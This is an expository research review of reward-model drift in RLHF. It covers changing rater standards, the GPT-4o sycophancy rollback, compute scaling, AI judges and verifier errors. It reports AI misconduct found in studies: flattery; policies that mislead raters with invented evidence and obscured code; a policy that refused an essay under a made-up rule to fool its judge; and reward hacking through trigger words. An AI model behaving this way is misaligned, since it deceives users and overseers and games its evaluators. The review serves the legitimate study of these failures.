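*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves a general result that shows why flexibility matters. If a model can represent any function, has unlimited data, and keeps seeing every kind of input at least sometimes, changing how often each input appears does not change the best fit, because the best prediction for one input does not depend on the others. If people's standards also stay the same, a single retraining recovers their judgment. Gauthier and colleagues' formula is consistent with this result. When a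 reward model fits every answer perfectly, its loss gradient is zero, so every influence is zero and the steering term disappears.

Wolf and colleagues' reward models could not fit every answer perfectly, but they were flexible enough to benefit from pooled data. The larger models did better, as expected if limited capacity was part of the problem.

*The reference policy.* Training can be unstable even without a separate reward model, so better reward models do not remove every source of instability. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies the same loop in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons. Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with 80% probability, and all comparisons use the current policy's answers. If the KL penalty uses π₀ as a fixed reference, the policy can cycle among the three answers forever when the penalty's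 weight β is below about 0.17. If the reference is instead a mixture with 90% of its weight on the latest policy, the threshold rises to about 0.40. If the reference is always the latest policy, cycling can occur at any β.

When preferences form a consistent ranking, always using the latest policy as the reference eventually puts all the probability on the top answer. This follows from the earlier formula for resets, because each further round effectively weakens the penalty. The policy loses all variety, which leaves it little ability to adapt if people's judgments or the reward model later change. Chen and colleagues find that a fixed reference prevents complete collapse, and that it also stabilizes the cycles if updates are small enough.

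Resets, larger reward models and retained data address different parts of the loop, and their separate effects in language models are still uncertain. Gauthier and colleagues varied capacity and data retention only in the ten-dimensional simulation. In the Llama pipeline, training all of the reward model's weights on all past comparisons might have removed much of the advantage they found for FPO.

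## When the human judgments themselves change

The simulations described so far used judges whose standards never changed. With such judges, fresh labels train the reward model on what people want from the policy's latest answers. When the judges' standards change (target change), retraining fits the reward model to the new judgments, whether or not they are closer to what the developer wants.

Human judgments can change because the developer hires different raters or rewrites their guidelines, because engineers mix another kind of feedback into the reward, or because the policy's answers become too hard to judge. In the last case, raters may apply the same standards as before, but their verdicts less often match those they would give with more time or knowledge. A reward model can then predict the raters' choices very well while agreeing less with the judgments the developer intended it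 to learn.

### New raters, new guidelines and rising standards

Different groups of raters often prefer different answers. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared crowdworkers with screened experts on MultiPref, a public dataset in which two people from each group judged every pair of answers. On the 2,885 pairs where both groups were internally unanimous, the groups' verdicts differed on 23.6%, including 9.2% where they chose opposite winners. These were the easier pairs. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs.

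Both groups' labels ranked the dataset's six language models in the same order, because most of the differences canceled out when averaged. A reward model learns from individual pairs, so the differences may affect it more, although Jha did not train one. Three language model judges also agreed with the crowd 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts, so replacing experts with such a judge would change the target too.

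Crowds and experts also differ on empathy. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports a median agreement of 0.33 between crowd and expert ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The crowd gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of 21 components of empathy.

Guidelines matter because raters interpret the same word differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If new guidelines specify one of these meanings, some verdicts will reverse.

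When rating guidelines change, old labels can make the reward model less accurate. Suppose 70% of raters preferred the more cautious answer in a pair under the old guidelines, but only 30% do under the new ones. If engineers pool equal numbers of old and new labels, the reward model learns that the two answers are equally good, which is wrong under both sets of guidelines. With three old labels for every new one, 60% of the labels favor the cautious answer, so the reward model scores that answer higher. The advantage of pooling in Wolf and colleagues' simulation may therefore disappear after such a change.

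People also contradict themselves when nothing has changed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% where they had originally called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. This inconsistency need not mean that their standards changed. Ignoring ties, a rater who has an independent 80% chance of picking a particular answer each time will give matching verdicts 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

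In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of real change. They asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices over three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to the repeated questions about 6–20% of the time on average. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

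In a dataset of harm ratings on a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters gave scores 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A developer who starts screening raters for consistency may therefore also change what the reward model learns to score as harmful.

The largest study of changing standards is *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which analyzed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The votes were cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an overall average share of 17.1%. Among votes by the same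 person, the share rose by 1.90 points a month, and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote. Controlling for language, difficulty and conversation length lowered the estimate only to 1.57 points, though the prompts may have become harder in ways the data do not record.

Relative judgments were much more stable. During 2024, among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. If people become equally stricter about every answer, this is like subtracting a constant from all the scores, which cancels in comparisons but not in feedback on single answers, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

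### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI added that kind of feedback to the reward for an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favor agreeable answers, so the new signal probably added to the sycophancy.

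An invented example shows how this can happen without any change in the original reward model. Suppose it scores a candid answer 0.6 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.4 points higher. If the thumbs signal has weight λ and the original reward has weight 1 − λ, the candid answer's advantage is

0.6(1 − λ) − 0.4λ = 0.6 − λ.

The candid answer leads by 0.4 points when λ is 0.2, but the flattering one scores higher once λ exceeds 0.6. Weights below 0.6 still reduce the incentive to be candid. OpenAI did not publish the weights it used or test results for each change, so we don't know how much the thumbs signal contributed.

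The offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. That trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly repeated the feedback used in the reward. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

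The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behavior was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight.

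People can approve of an answer at first and later change their minds. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) asked people to rate answers when they received them and again after acting on them. Participants often revised their first ratings, especially for accuracy and relevance.

### Answers that raters can no longer judge well

Raters can also approve an answer because they miss its mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes this more common. They used two tasks with known correct answers:

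- In QuALITY, the policy read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each response. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read in that time.
- In APPS, the policy wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run tests of their own.

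For QuALITY, they trained one policy against a reward model built from human judgments of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For APPS, the reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. For 250 questions per task, the raters then judged answers from the policies before and after RLHF, without knowing which answers came from which.

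| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

A false positive is a wrong answer that a rater approved. Approval rose in all three experiments, while correctness barely improved. In the first, the raters' error rate ended at 58.5%, worse than chance. If half the answers were correct, raters would have approved wrong answers 17 percentage points more often than right ones.

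The raters did not seem to be trying less hard. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF. The trained policies invented more convincing evidence and wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, correctness improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore seems to have caused the problem.

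In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious faults in the QuALITY setup. The training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check it.

They repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of staying near chance. When they restored the missing-information problem but kept the other changes, accuracy improved little, but it no longer fell as proxy reward rose.

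*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers that truncation is common in RLHF software, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates raters who lack time to check a long source. The critics respond that the original paper never mentioned these choices and presented its setup as standard practice.

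The critique greatly weakens the QuALITY experiments as evidence about ordinary RLHF. But the critics did not repeat the human study, so the critique does not refute the finding that people approved more wrong answers from these policies. The APPS result is less affected. The code cut off about a third of the programming prompts, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

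*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and misleading half-truths.

### Why fresh labels may not restore the target

Collecting more labels reduces random error. Suppose 73% of people prefer the better answer, and raters accidentally record the wrong choice 20% of the time. The better answer then receives

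0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.2 = 63.8%

of the labels. The reward model learns a gap of 0.57 instead of 1, but with enough labels it still ranks the answers correctly.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a plain correct one. Collecting more labels only brings the reward model closer to scoring the wrong answer higher by log(60/40), or 0.41. Majority voting makes the problem worse, because the wrong answer wins the majority 75% of the time with 11 independent raters and 98% of the time with 101. Retraining on the policy's latest answers does not help if the same raters judge them under the same conditions.

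A rising reward score doesn't rule out this problem either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted half of the labels used to train a reward model. Best-of-n sampling was then no real improvement over choosing answers at random, but the chosen answers' scores kept rising with n. Wu also secretly swapped people's recorded preferences, and they missed 91% of the swaps. Asking raters to confirm their own labels may therefore catch few errors.

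### When a changed preference is a legitimate target

Sometimes the new judgment is the right one. If a developer rewrites the guidelines to correct a mistake, the reward model should follow the new labels, even though it will agree less with the old ones. Users may also have good reason to expect more from a language model than they did in 2023. Chen, Zheng and Zhu therefore recommend reporting both satisfaction by current standards and a measure based on a fixed standard.

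It can be hard to tell whether a change is legitimate. Some participants in Keswani and colleagues' study considered fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired. The researchers argue that developers cannot tell which explanation is right from people's choices alone, and also need to ask people for their reasons.

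One possible test of a judgment is whether the person would stand by it after learning more. The QuALITY raters earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one, so approving a wrong answer went against their own aims. In such cases, experts with more time could provide better labels.

The GPT-4o episode is less clear-cut. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. But some users may have liked the flattering answers and still preferred them after thinking it over. Collecting better labels cannot settle whether the reward model should follow those users or OpenAI's written standard.

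## What more compute can and cannot fix

The claim that more compute does not cure drift rests on a short argument:

1. A reward model drifts because it lacks information about how people judge the policy's new answers.
2. Extra training compute does not supply that information.
3. A larger cluster alone therefore does not cure drift.

The first premise leaves out some causes of drift. A reward model may be too small to represent people's judgments, or it may become less accurate on old comparisons when engineers retrain it on new ones. More compute can help with both, because it lets engineers train larger models and train on the full history of comparisons.

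The second premise has some formal support. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) with a checker that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Correctness affects a record of every prompt, answer, verdict and gradient in training only through the checker's verdicts, so the record looks the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. No analysis of it can distinguish the two cases, however long training runs, and no correction based on it alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking fewer correct answers.

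Moya and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers added true labels for a random quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% of test answers were correct. Labeling every accepted answer raised this only to 97.2%. The setup made failure likely, since 30% of the initial fine-tuning examples already contained this kind of error.

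The proof assumes that the checker is the only source of information about correctness. It rules out learning more by training longer on the same reward, but not getting help from a second model that has information the checker lacks.

### More steps, samples and prompts

With a fixed reward model, more optimization steps move the policy further along the same overoptimization curve, and steps past the peak make the policy worse. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du et al., 2024) reports a milder form of this problem. As PPO continued, the reward rose steadily, while scores on math and coding benchmarks improved quickly and then leveled off.

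They also varied the number of answers PPO samples per prompt, from 1 to 16. Most of the improvement came between 1 and 4 samples, and scores had largely leveled off by 16. The table gives average scores on five reasoning and knowledge benchmarks for a 9-billion-parameter policy, which scored 50.7 before PPO.

| Answers per prompt | Reward model with 9 billion parameters | Reward model with 32 billion parameters |
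|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |

Four times as many samples added 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and 0.1 with the larger one. The larger reward model did better with 4 samples than the smaller one did with 16.

A plateau is what one would expect if sampling reduces random error but leaves the reward model's own error in place. Suppose the reward model overrates a certain kind of answer by 1 point, and an estimate from a single sample also has random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The typical total error with n samples is then

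√(1² + 2²/n),

which is 2.2 points for one sample, 1.4 for four and 1.1 for sixteen. It never falls below 1, because every sample gets its score from the same reward model.

On AlignBench, a benchmark of general chat quality, scores dropped significantly at 16 samples, and the smaller reward model led to better results than the larger one. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have fitted noise in the preference data. AlignBench is closer to human preference than the math and coding tests are, so the gains in the table do not show that the rewards matched human judgment more closely.

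Larger policies also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. A larger policy starts with higher task performance and has less room to improve, so the smaller gain does not necessarily mean the reward model scored its answers less accurately.

Developers can also train the policy on more prompts, which uses more compute but requires no new human judgments. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this at ByteDance. The researchers added 5 million prompts to an original set of 1 million and saw no improvement. Test scores peaked at around 3,500 steps and then gradually declined.

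The reward scores on the new prompts suggested why. A score of 0.5 meant the policy's answer was rated as good as a reference answer, and about 90% of the new prompts scored higher than that. The researchers read the answers and found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references and contained patterns that inflated the score. Performance improved when they kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, but fell again when they kept 20% or 50%.

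The additional prompts in the larger selections had higher scores, which made them more vulnerable to this kind of exploitation. So the decline may be due to which prompts the researchers added rather than how many. They also tested the larger selections only on the smaller of their two policies, which has about 25 billion parameters. Still, the experiment shows that using more compute on more prompts can make a policy worse when the reward model is unreliable on them.

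### Larger reward models

Larger reward models do help. Gao and colleagues found that they raise the peak of the overoptimization curve, and they also did better in Wolf and colleagues' four-round simulation. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar benefit at a scale closer to that of commercial systems. It compares reward models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters in the same RLHF recipe. The largest produced the highest scores on ArenaHard, a benchmark that compares answers to difficult user requests. Policies trained with the smallest reward model tended to raise their rewards by writing longer answers, while the largest kept answer lengths much more stable. The largest reward model also led to about 3% higher accuracy on problems from the 2025 AIME math competition, although coding scores differed by less than 1%.

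A larger reward model can represent more complicated judgments. It also usually starts with more knowledge from pretraining, so it may learn a better rule from the same comparisons. This weakens the second premise, since more compute lets developers use information about human preferences already in ordinary text. But that text may not show how people would judge a new kind of answer.

A larger reward model does not by itself stop overoptimization. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters to reproduce a stronger model's scores. Policies trained with the larger judges generally reached a higher peak gold reward, and the decline began later. But by the end of training, every policy had severely overoptimized its judge.

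The benefit of scale also depends on what the reward model has to judge. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of preference models at different scales, found no consistent improvement with scale in subjective domains. It attributes this partly to people's preferences about style, and recommends better annotation rather than more pretraining data in these domains.

### Faster rounds and people's time

A faster cluster shortens only the part of each round that machines perform. Suppose a developer spends 10 days collecting human comparisons and 4 days training the reward model and policy, for a total of 14 days. If doubling the cluster halves the training time, the round takes 12 days. Even an infinitely fast cluster would only reduce the round to 10 days. If the developer instead kept the original cluster and doubled the number of raters, labeling would take 5 days and the round would take 9.

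In a year, the original cluster completes 26 rounds and the infinitely fast one completes 36. Under Gao and colleagues' untested formula for repeated rounds, the added gain grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the ten extra rounds would increase that gain by only about 10%.

The developer could also have people label the previous policy's answers while the next policy trains. This gives a 10-day cycle on the original cluster, but the comparisons are one version out of date. A faster cluster avoids that delay.

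The developer can also shorten the 10 days of labeling. If raters produce 1,000 comparisons a day, the developer can retrain after each day's work instead of waiting for 10,000. With 4 days of training per round, the raters would spend most of their time waiting or judging old answers. If training took minutes, they could work continuously on answers from a policy updated that day. The number of labels per day would stay the same, but each label would be more relevant to the current policy.

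### Getting more from each label

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind come close to this limit, and their results are the most serious challenge to the second premise. Their online method, described earlier, updates the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 comparisons. They also use compute to choose which answers to compare.

A small constant, which the researchers call an affirmative nudge, keeps this method from collapsing. Suppose the reward model gives one answer in a pair a 70% chance of being preferred, and the nudge is 0.05. The training signals for the two answers are +0.2 and −0.2 without the nudge, and +0.25 and −0.15 with it. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version of the policy also limited the damage, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

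The system uses estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to choose comparisons. To produce these estimates, the researchers add 100 small networks, or heads, to the reward model's main network. Each head combines a fixed random network with one trained on the comparisons. The random networks make the heads' predictions differ at first. Training brings those predictions closer together on answers like those already compared, but they can still differ on unfamiliar ones. Together, the heads increase the reward model's size by well under 5%.

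For each prompt, the policy generates 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs. Each head predicts the probability that the first answer in a pair would win, and the system requests a judgment on the pair for which these predictions vary most. If all 100 heads predict 50%, meaning an even split among people, the variance is zero and another judgment would give the reward model little new information. If half of the heads predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a judgment would show which heads are more accurate.

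In an example from the paper, the task was to classify the sentiment of a passage about water intake as positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", which mean the same thing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral".

Compute also lets the policy get more training from each label. For every 64 comparisons, the online method generates 16 answers to each of 128 prompts, or 2,048 in total. The judge sees at most 128 of them. The reward model scores the rest, and the policy learns from pairs of high- and low-scoring answers.

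The complete method needs fewer than 20,000 labels instead of 200,000, but it generates and scores many more answers per label, so using fewer labels does not mean it uses less total computation.

The researchers also project that a million labels would match a billion under the ordinary method, a 1,000-fold gain. To calculate this, they fitted a curve to each method's win rate against the starting policy:

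w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)⁻ᵇ,

where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants chosen to fit the results. Setting the two curves equal shows that the number of labels the ordinary method needs grows as a power of the number the new method uses. The reported matches (20,000 with 200,000, and 1 million with 1 billion) imply a power of about 2.2. If the true power were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold instead of 1,000-fold. The experiments had only 200,000 training prompts, with one comparison each, so the billion-label figure lies 5,000 times beyond the data.

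The labels were also simulated. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback generated every label according to the Bradley–Terry model. The labels were noisy, but the preferences behind them had exactly the form that the learned reward model assumed. The same simulator was used to calculate the final win rates, so the results do not show whether people would prefer the answers.

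It also responded immediately, which people can't do. At 64 comparisons per update, 20,000 labels require 313 updates. If raters needed an hour for each batch, collecting the labels would take 13 days of uninterrupted work. Hiring more raters to work in parallel could shorten this, but training would still have to pause for each batch.

Even with these limits, the experiment shows that the second premise is too broad. Using compute to choose informative questions about the current policy's answers made each judgment more useful, though it created no new judgments. Hou and colleagues' plateau is therefore not a permanent limit on RLHF. Neither is the slow logarithmic growth found by Aouad and colleagues, because their theory assumes that developers choose comparisons without knowing anything about the rewards. But a larger cluster running the ordinary method would not achieve the same saving,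 because the saving depends on using the compute differently.

### Labels from AI judges

Developers can also use compute to produce labels by having a language model judge the answers, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). This removes the wait for human raters. The labels add information if the judge has learned something relevant that the reward model has not. If the judge consistently makes the same mistake, more labels only train the reward model to reproduce that mistake more precisely.

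Liu and colleagues tested whether judges improve when they use more compute to reason before giving a score. They trained smaller judges on scores from a gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and then used the smaller judges to reward policies. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the gold judge, an 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement rose from 79.9 to 89.3 as its average reasoning grew from 43 to 982 tokens. Running the reasoning judges took as many computers as training the policy did.

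Policies trained with judges that did not reason eventually lost gold reward, while those trained with the best reasoning judges, which use more compute, continued to gain it. But when the researchers inspected 100 answers from one policy trained with a reasoning judge, they found that it had learned to deceive the gold judge. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, invented a rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The same strategy also fooled GPT-4.1, a different judge, which preferred the policy to a much stronger baseline model about 90% of the time on the creative writing part of ArenaHard.

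More reasoning had made the small judge a better copy of the gold judge, including its weaknesses. This improvement depended on information from the gold judge as well as longer reasoning. When small judges learned to reason without seeing the gold judge's reasoning, the policies trained with them lost gold reward much as before.

Adding a critic can help more than adding reasoning to a single judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a policy model solves math problems, a critic challenges the solution, and a weaker model judges the exchange. The policy was comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. Without a critic, the policy quickly learned to exploit the judge's errors. With a critic, the judge remained accurate throughout training, and the policy reached a higher peak accuracy. The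 improvement closed 45% of the gap to a performance ceiling (the "performance gap recovered").

A plausible reason is that checking a reported mistake is easier than finding one. The critic's compute then gives the judge evidence it would otherwise have missed. Math problems have correct answers, but it is less clear what a critic could point out when people disagree about tone or tact. Debate also needs careful balancing, because the critic can learn to exploit the judge.

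A stronger AI grader can also be worth the extra compute. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, for training policies on medical and scientific questions. Each prompt has a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer, and the reward depends on how many criteria the grader marks as satisfied. A panel of three leading models checked the graders' decisions.

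They looked at the criteria that each grader had newly marked as satisfied since the previous checkpoint, and counted how often the whole panel disagreed:

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39% rising to 65% | 63% rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak grader, a growing share of the policy's apparent progress was false. Making the policy larger did not help, since the medical result was similar at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The difference between the weak and strong graders also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader kept improving until the end of training.

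The strong grader could not make up for what the rubrics left out. When the three panel models judged the medical answers using the rubrics, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but when they judged overall quality without the rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or other faults. The trained policy wrote more complete answers, but they were less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Because the panel consists of language models, these results do not directly show what doctors or patients would prefer.

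Nor can developers rely on averaging many judges. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of errors in automated rewards. One of these found that nine leading AI judges make such similar errors that they are worth only about two independent votes. If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ between their errors, n judges are worth

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For nine to be worth two, ρ must be about 0.44. No number of such judges could then be worth more than 1/0.44, or 2.3. Paying for a thousand of them would add almost nothing.

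### Rewards that a program can check

A program that runs code or compares an answer with a known solution can judge each new answer from the current policy, using little compute and without reproducing a language model's preferences. Shen and colleagues found that the scoring method greatly affected how long training remained useful. On tasks scored by a Bradley–Terry reward model, performance improved until about step 2,100 and then declined. When a language model compared each answer with a known solution, improvement lasted until about step 2,800. On tasks checked by specialized programs, scores were still improving when training ended.

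More optimization steps therefore help when the reward stays accurate. But these tasks differed in subject as well as reward type, so some of the contrast may come from the tasks themselves.

Programs can check only part of what people care about. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) treats checkers as exact in mathematics and code, but warns that elsewhere they are proxies, and that nobody measures how far they are from the true goal. A unit test can check whether a program returns the right result, but not whether the explanation is clear to a beginner. If a developer moves training toward checkable tasks, the policy may improve at those tasks while the reward model for clarity or tact drifts as before.

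Even math and code checkers make mistakes. In one audit reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% of the answers that a math checker rejected were correct. The checker often rejected them because they used a different format or notation. In another audit, researchers found that incorrect software patches passed the tests in 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems.

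Whether more compute can overcome such mistakes depends on their type. Suppose a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b, whatever the answer contains. Correct answers then earn an average reward of 1 − b, and wrong ones earn a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b.

If a is 10% and b is 20%, J is 0.7, so the signal is weaker but still points toward correct answers. More training can average out the random errors. In one study in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which reduces J to 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a math benchmark, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. However, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed.

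Errors that the policy can trigger are much more dangerous. In a controlled experiment on arithmetic, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The policy learned to include the word, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. More training makes this kind of error worse, because each rewarded mistake makes the next one more likely. When the trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, because correct answers earned the reward more reliably.

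AI judges are especially vulnerable to such triggers. On the MATH-500 benchmark, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers but accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. In another experiment, an AI judge approved answers that only began as if they contained reasoning, and the policy learned to exploit this. Eventually, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

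A checker can also become less accurate as the policy improves. One study in the survey tested a language model that judged solutions without a reference answer. As the model writing the solutions became stronger, the share of wrong solutions that the judge caught fell from 68% to 17%. This test did not involve reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi consider it only a hypothesis that checkers with reference answers deteriorate in the same way during training.

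A small amount of reliable outside information can make the compute useful again. The survey describes a method that rewards a policy for agreeing with its own most common answer. On its own, this method usually collapses in long runs because the policy becomes more confident in its mistakes. When researchers required the most common answer to pass a formal proof check, average performance on nine benchmarks nearly matched training with the true answers (35.4% compared with 35.6% for one model). In another experiment, researchers provided correct labels for 20% of the problems, which prevented collapse when they selected those problems deliberately but not when they selected them at random.

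## How drift is detected

Developers can measure drift directly by having people judge some of the current policy's answers and counting how often the reward model agrees. These human labels are slow to collect, so developers also use signals that software can compute without labels at every training step. These signals show whether the answers or the scores have changed, but not whether the reward model still scores answers correctly.

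### Scores and features of the answers

The easiest signal to obtain is the distribution of the reward model's scores on the latest answers. Engineers can compare it with the scores of the answers in the reward model's training data. If most new answers score higher than nearly all the training answers, the reward model is extrapolating. A sudden jump in scores within a few steps may mean that the policy has started producing something the reward model overrates. But successful training raises scores too, and slow exploitation can produce the same gradual rise as real improvement. Wolf and colleagues could compare the distributions of proxy and gold scores, but developers outside a simulation have no gold scores.

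Counting simple features of the answers can also reveal drift. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tracked several during RLHF. In their dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists, but after RLHF, about half of the policy's answers did. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied twice as much text from the post. When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

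Engineers can compare these counts with the training data. People had shown no preference for lists, so their judgments did not justify the increase in lists. They had slightly preferred longer summaries, but the policy's summaries were much longer than the summaries they had typically judged. The researchers identified these features by hand, though, so the software will miss changes that nobody thought to count.

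A count also doesn't show why a feature has spread. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, relates the change in a trait to its covariance with reproductive success. In RLHF, reward takes the place of reproductive success. Let t be 1 if an answer contains a list and 0 if it does not. For the best policy at a given KL penalty β, the formula given earlier implies

d E[t] / d(1/β) = Cov(r, t).

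A small bias in the reward model's scores can cause a large change in the answers. Suppose 8% of answers contain lists, and the reward model scores them half a point higher than other answers but otherwise scores all answers the same. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.2 multiplies the odds of a list by e^(0.5/0.2), or about 12, which raises the share of answers with lists from 8% to 51%.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the Price equation in a simulation of GRPO, and the equation's predictions closely matched the actual changes. Traits spread when they correlated with reward, but a trait that no answer displayed could not spread. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a related method for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. Apollo developed the method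 with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research and verified it across RL pipelines and models.

These pressures show which of the reward model's biases training is amplifying, but a trait can also spread because people like it. To tell the difference, developers would need human comparisons of answers with and without the trait. If people choose the answer with a list 52% of the time, their choices imply an advantage of log(52/48), or 0.08 points, so a reward model that adds half a point for a list is overrating lists.

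### Distance from familiar answers

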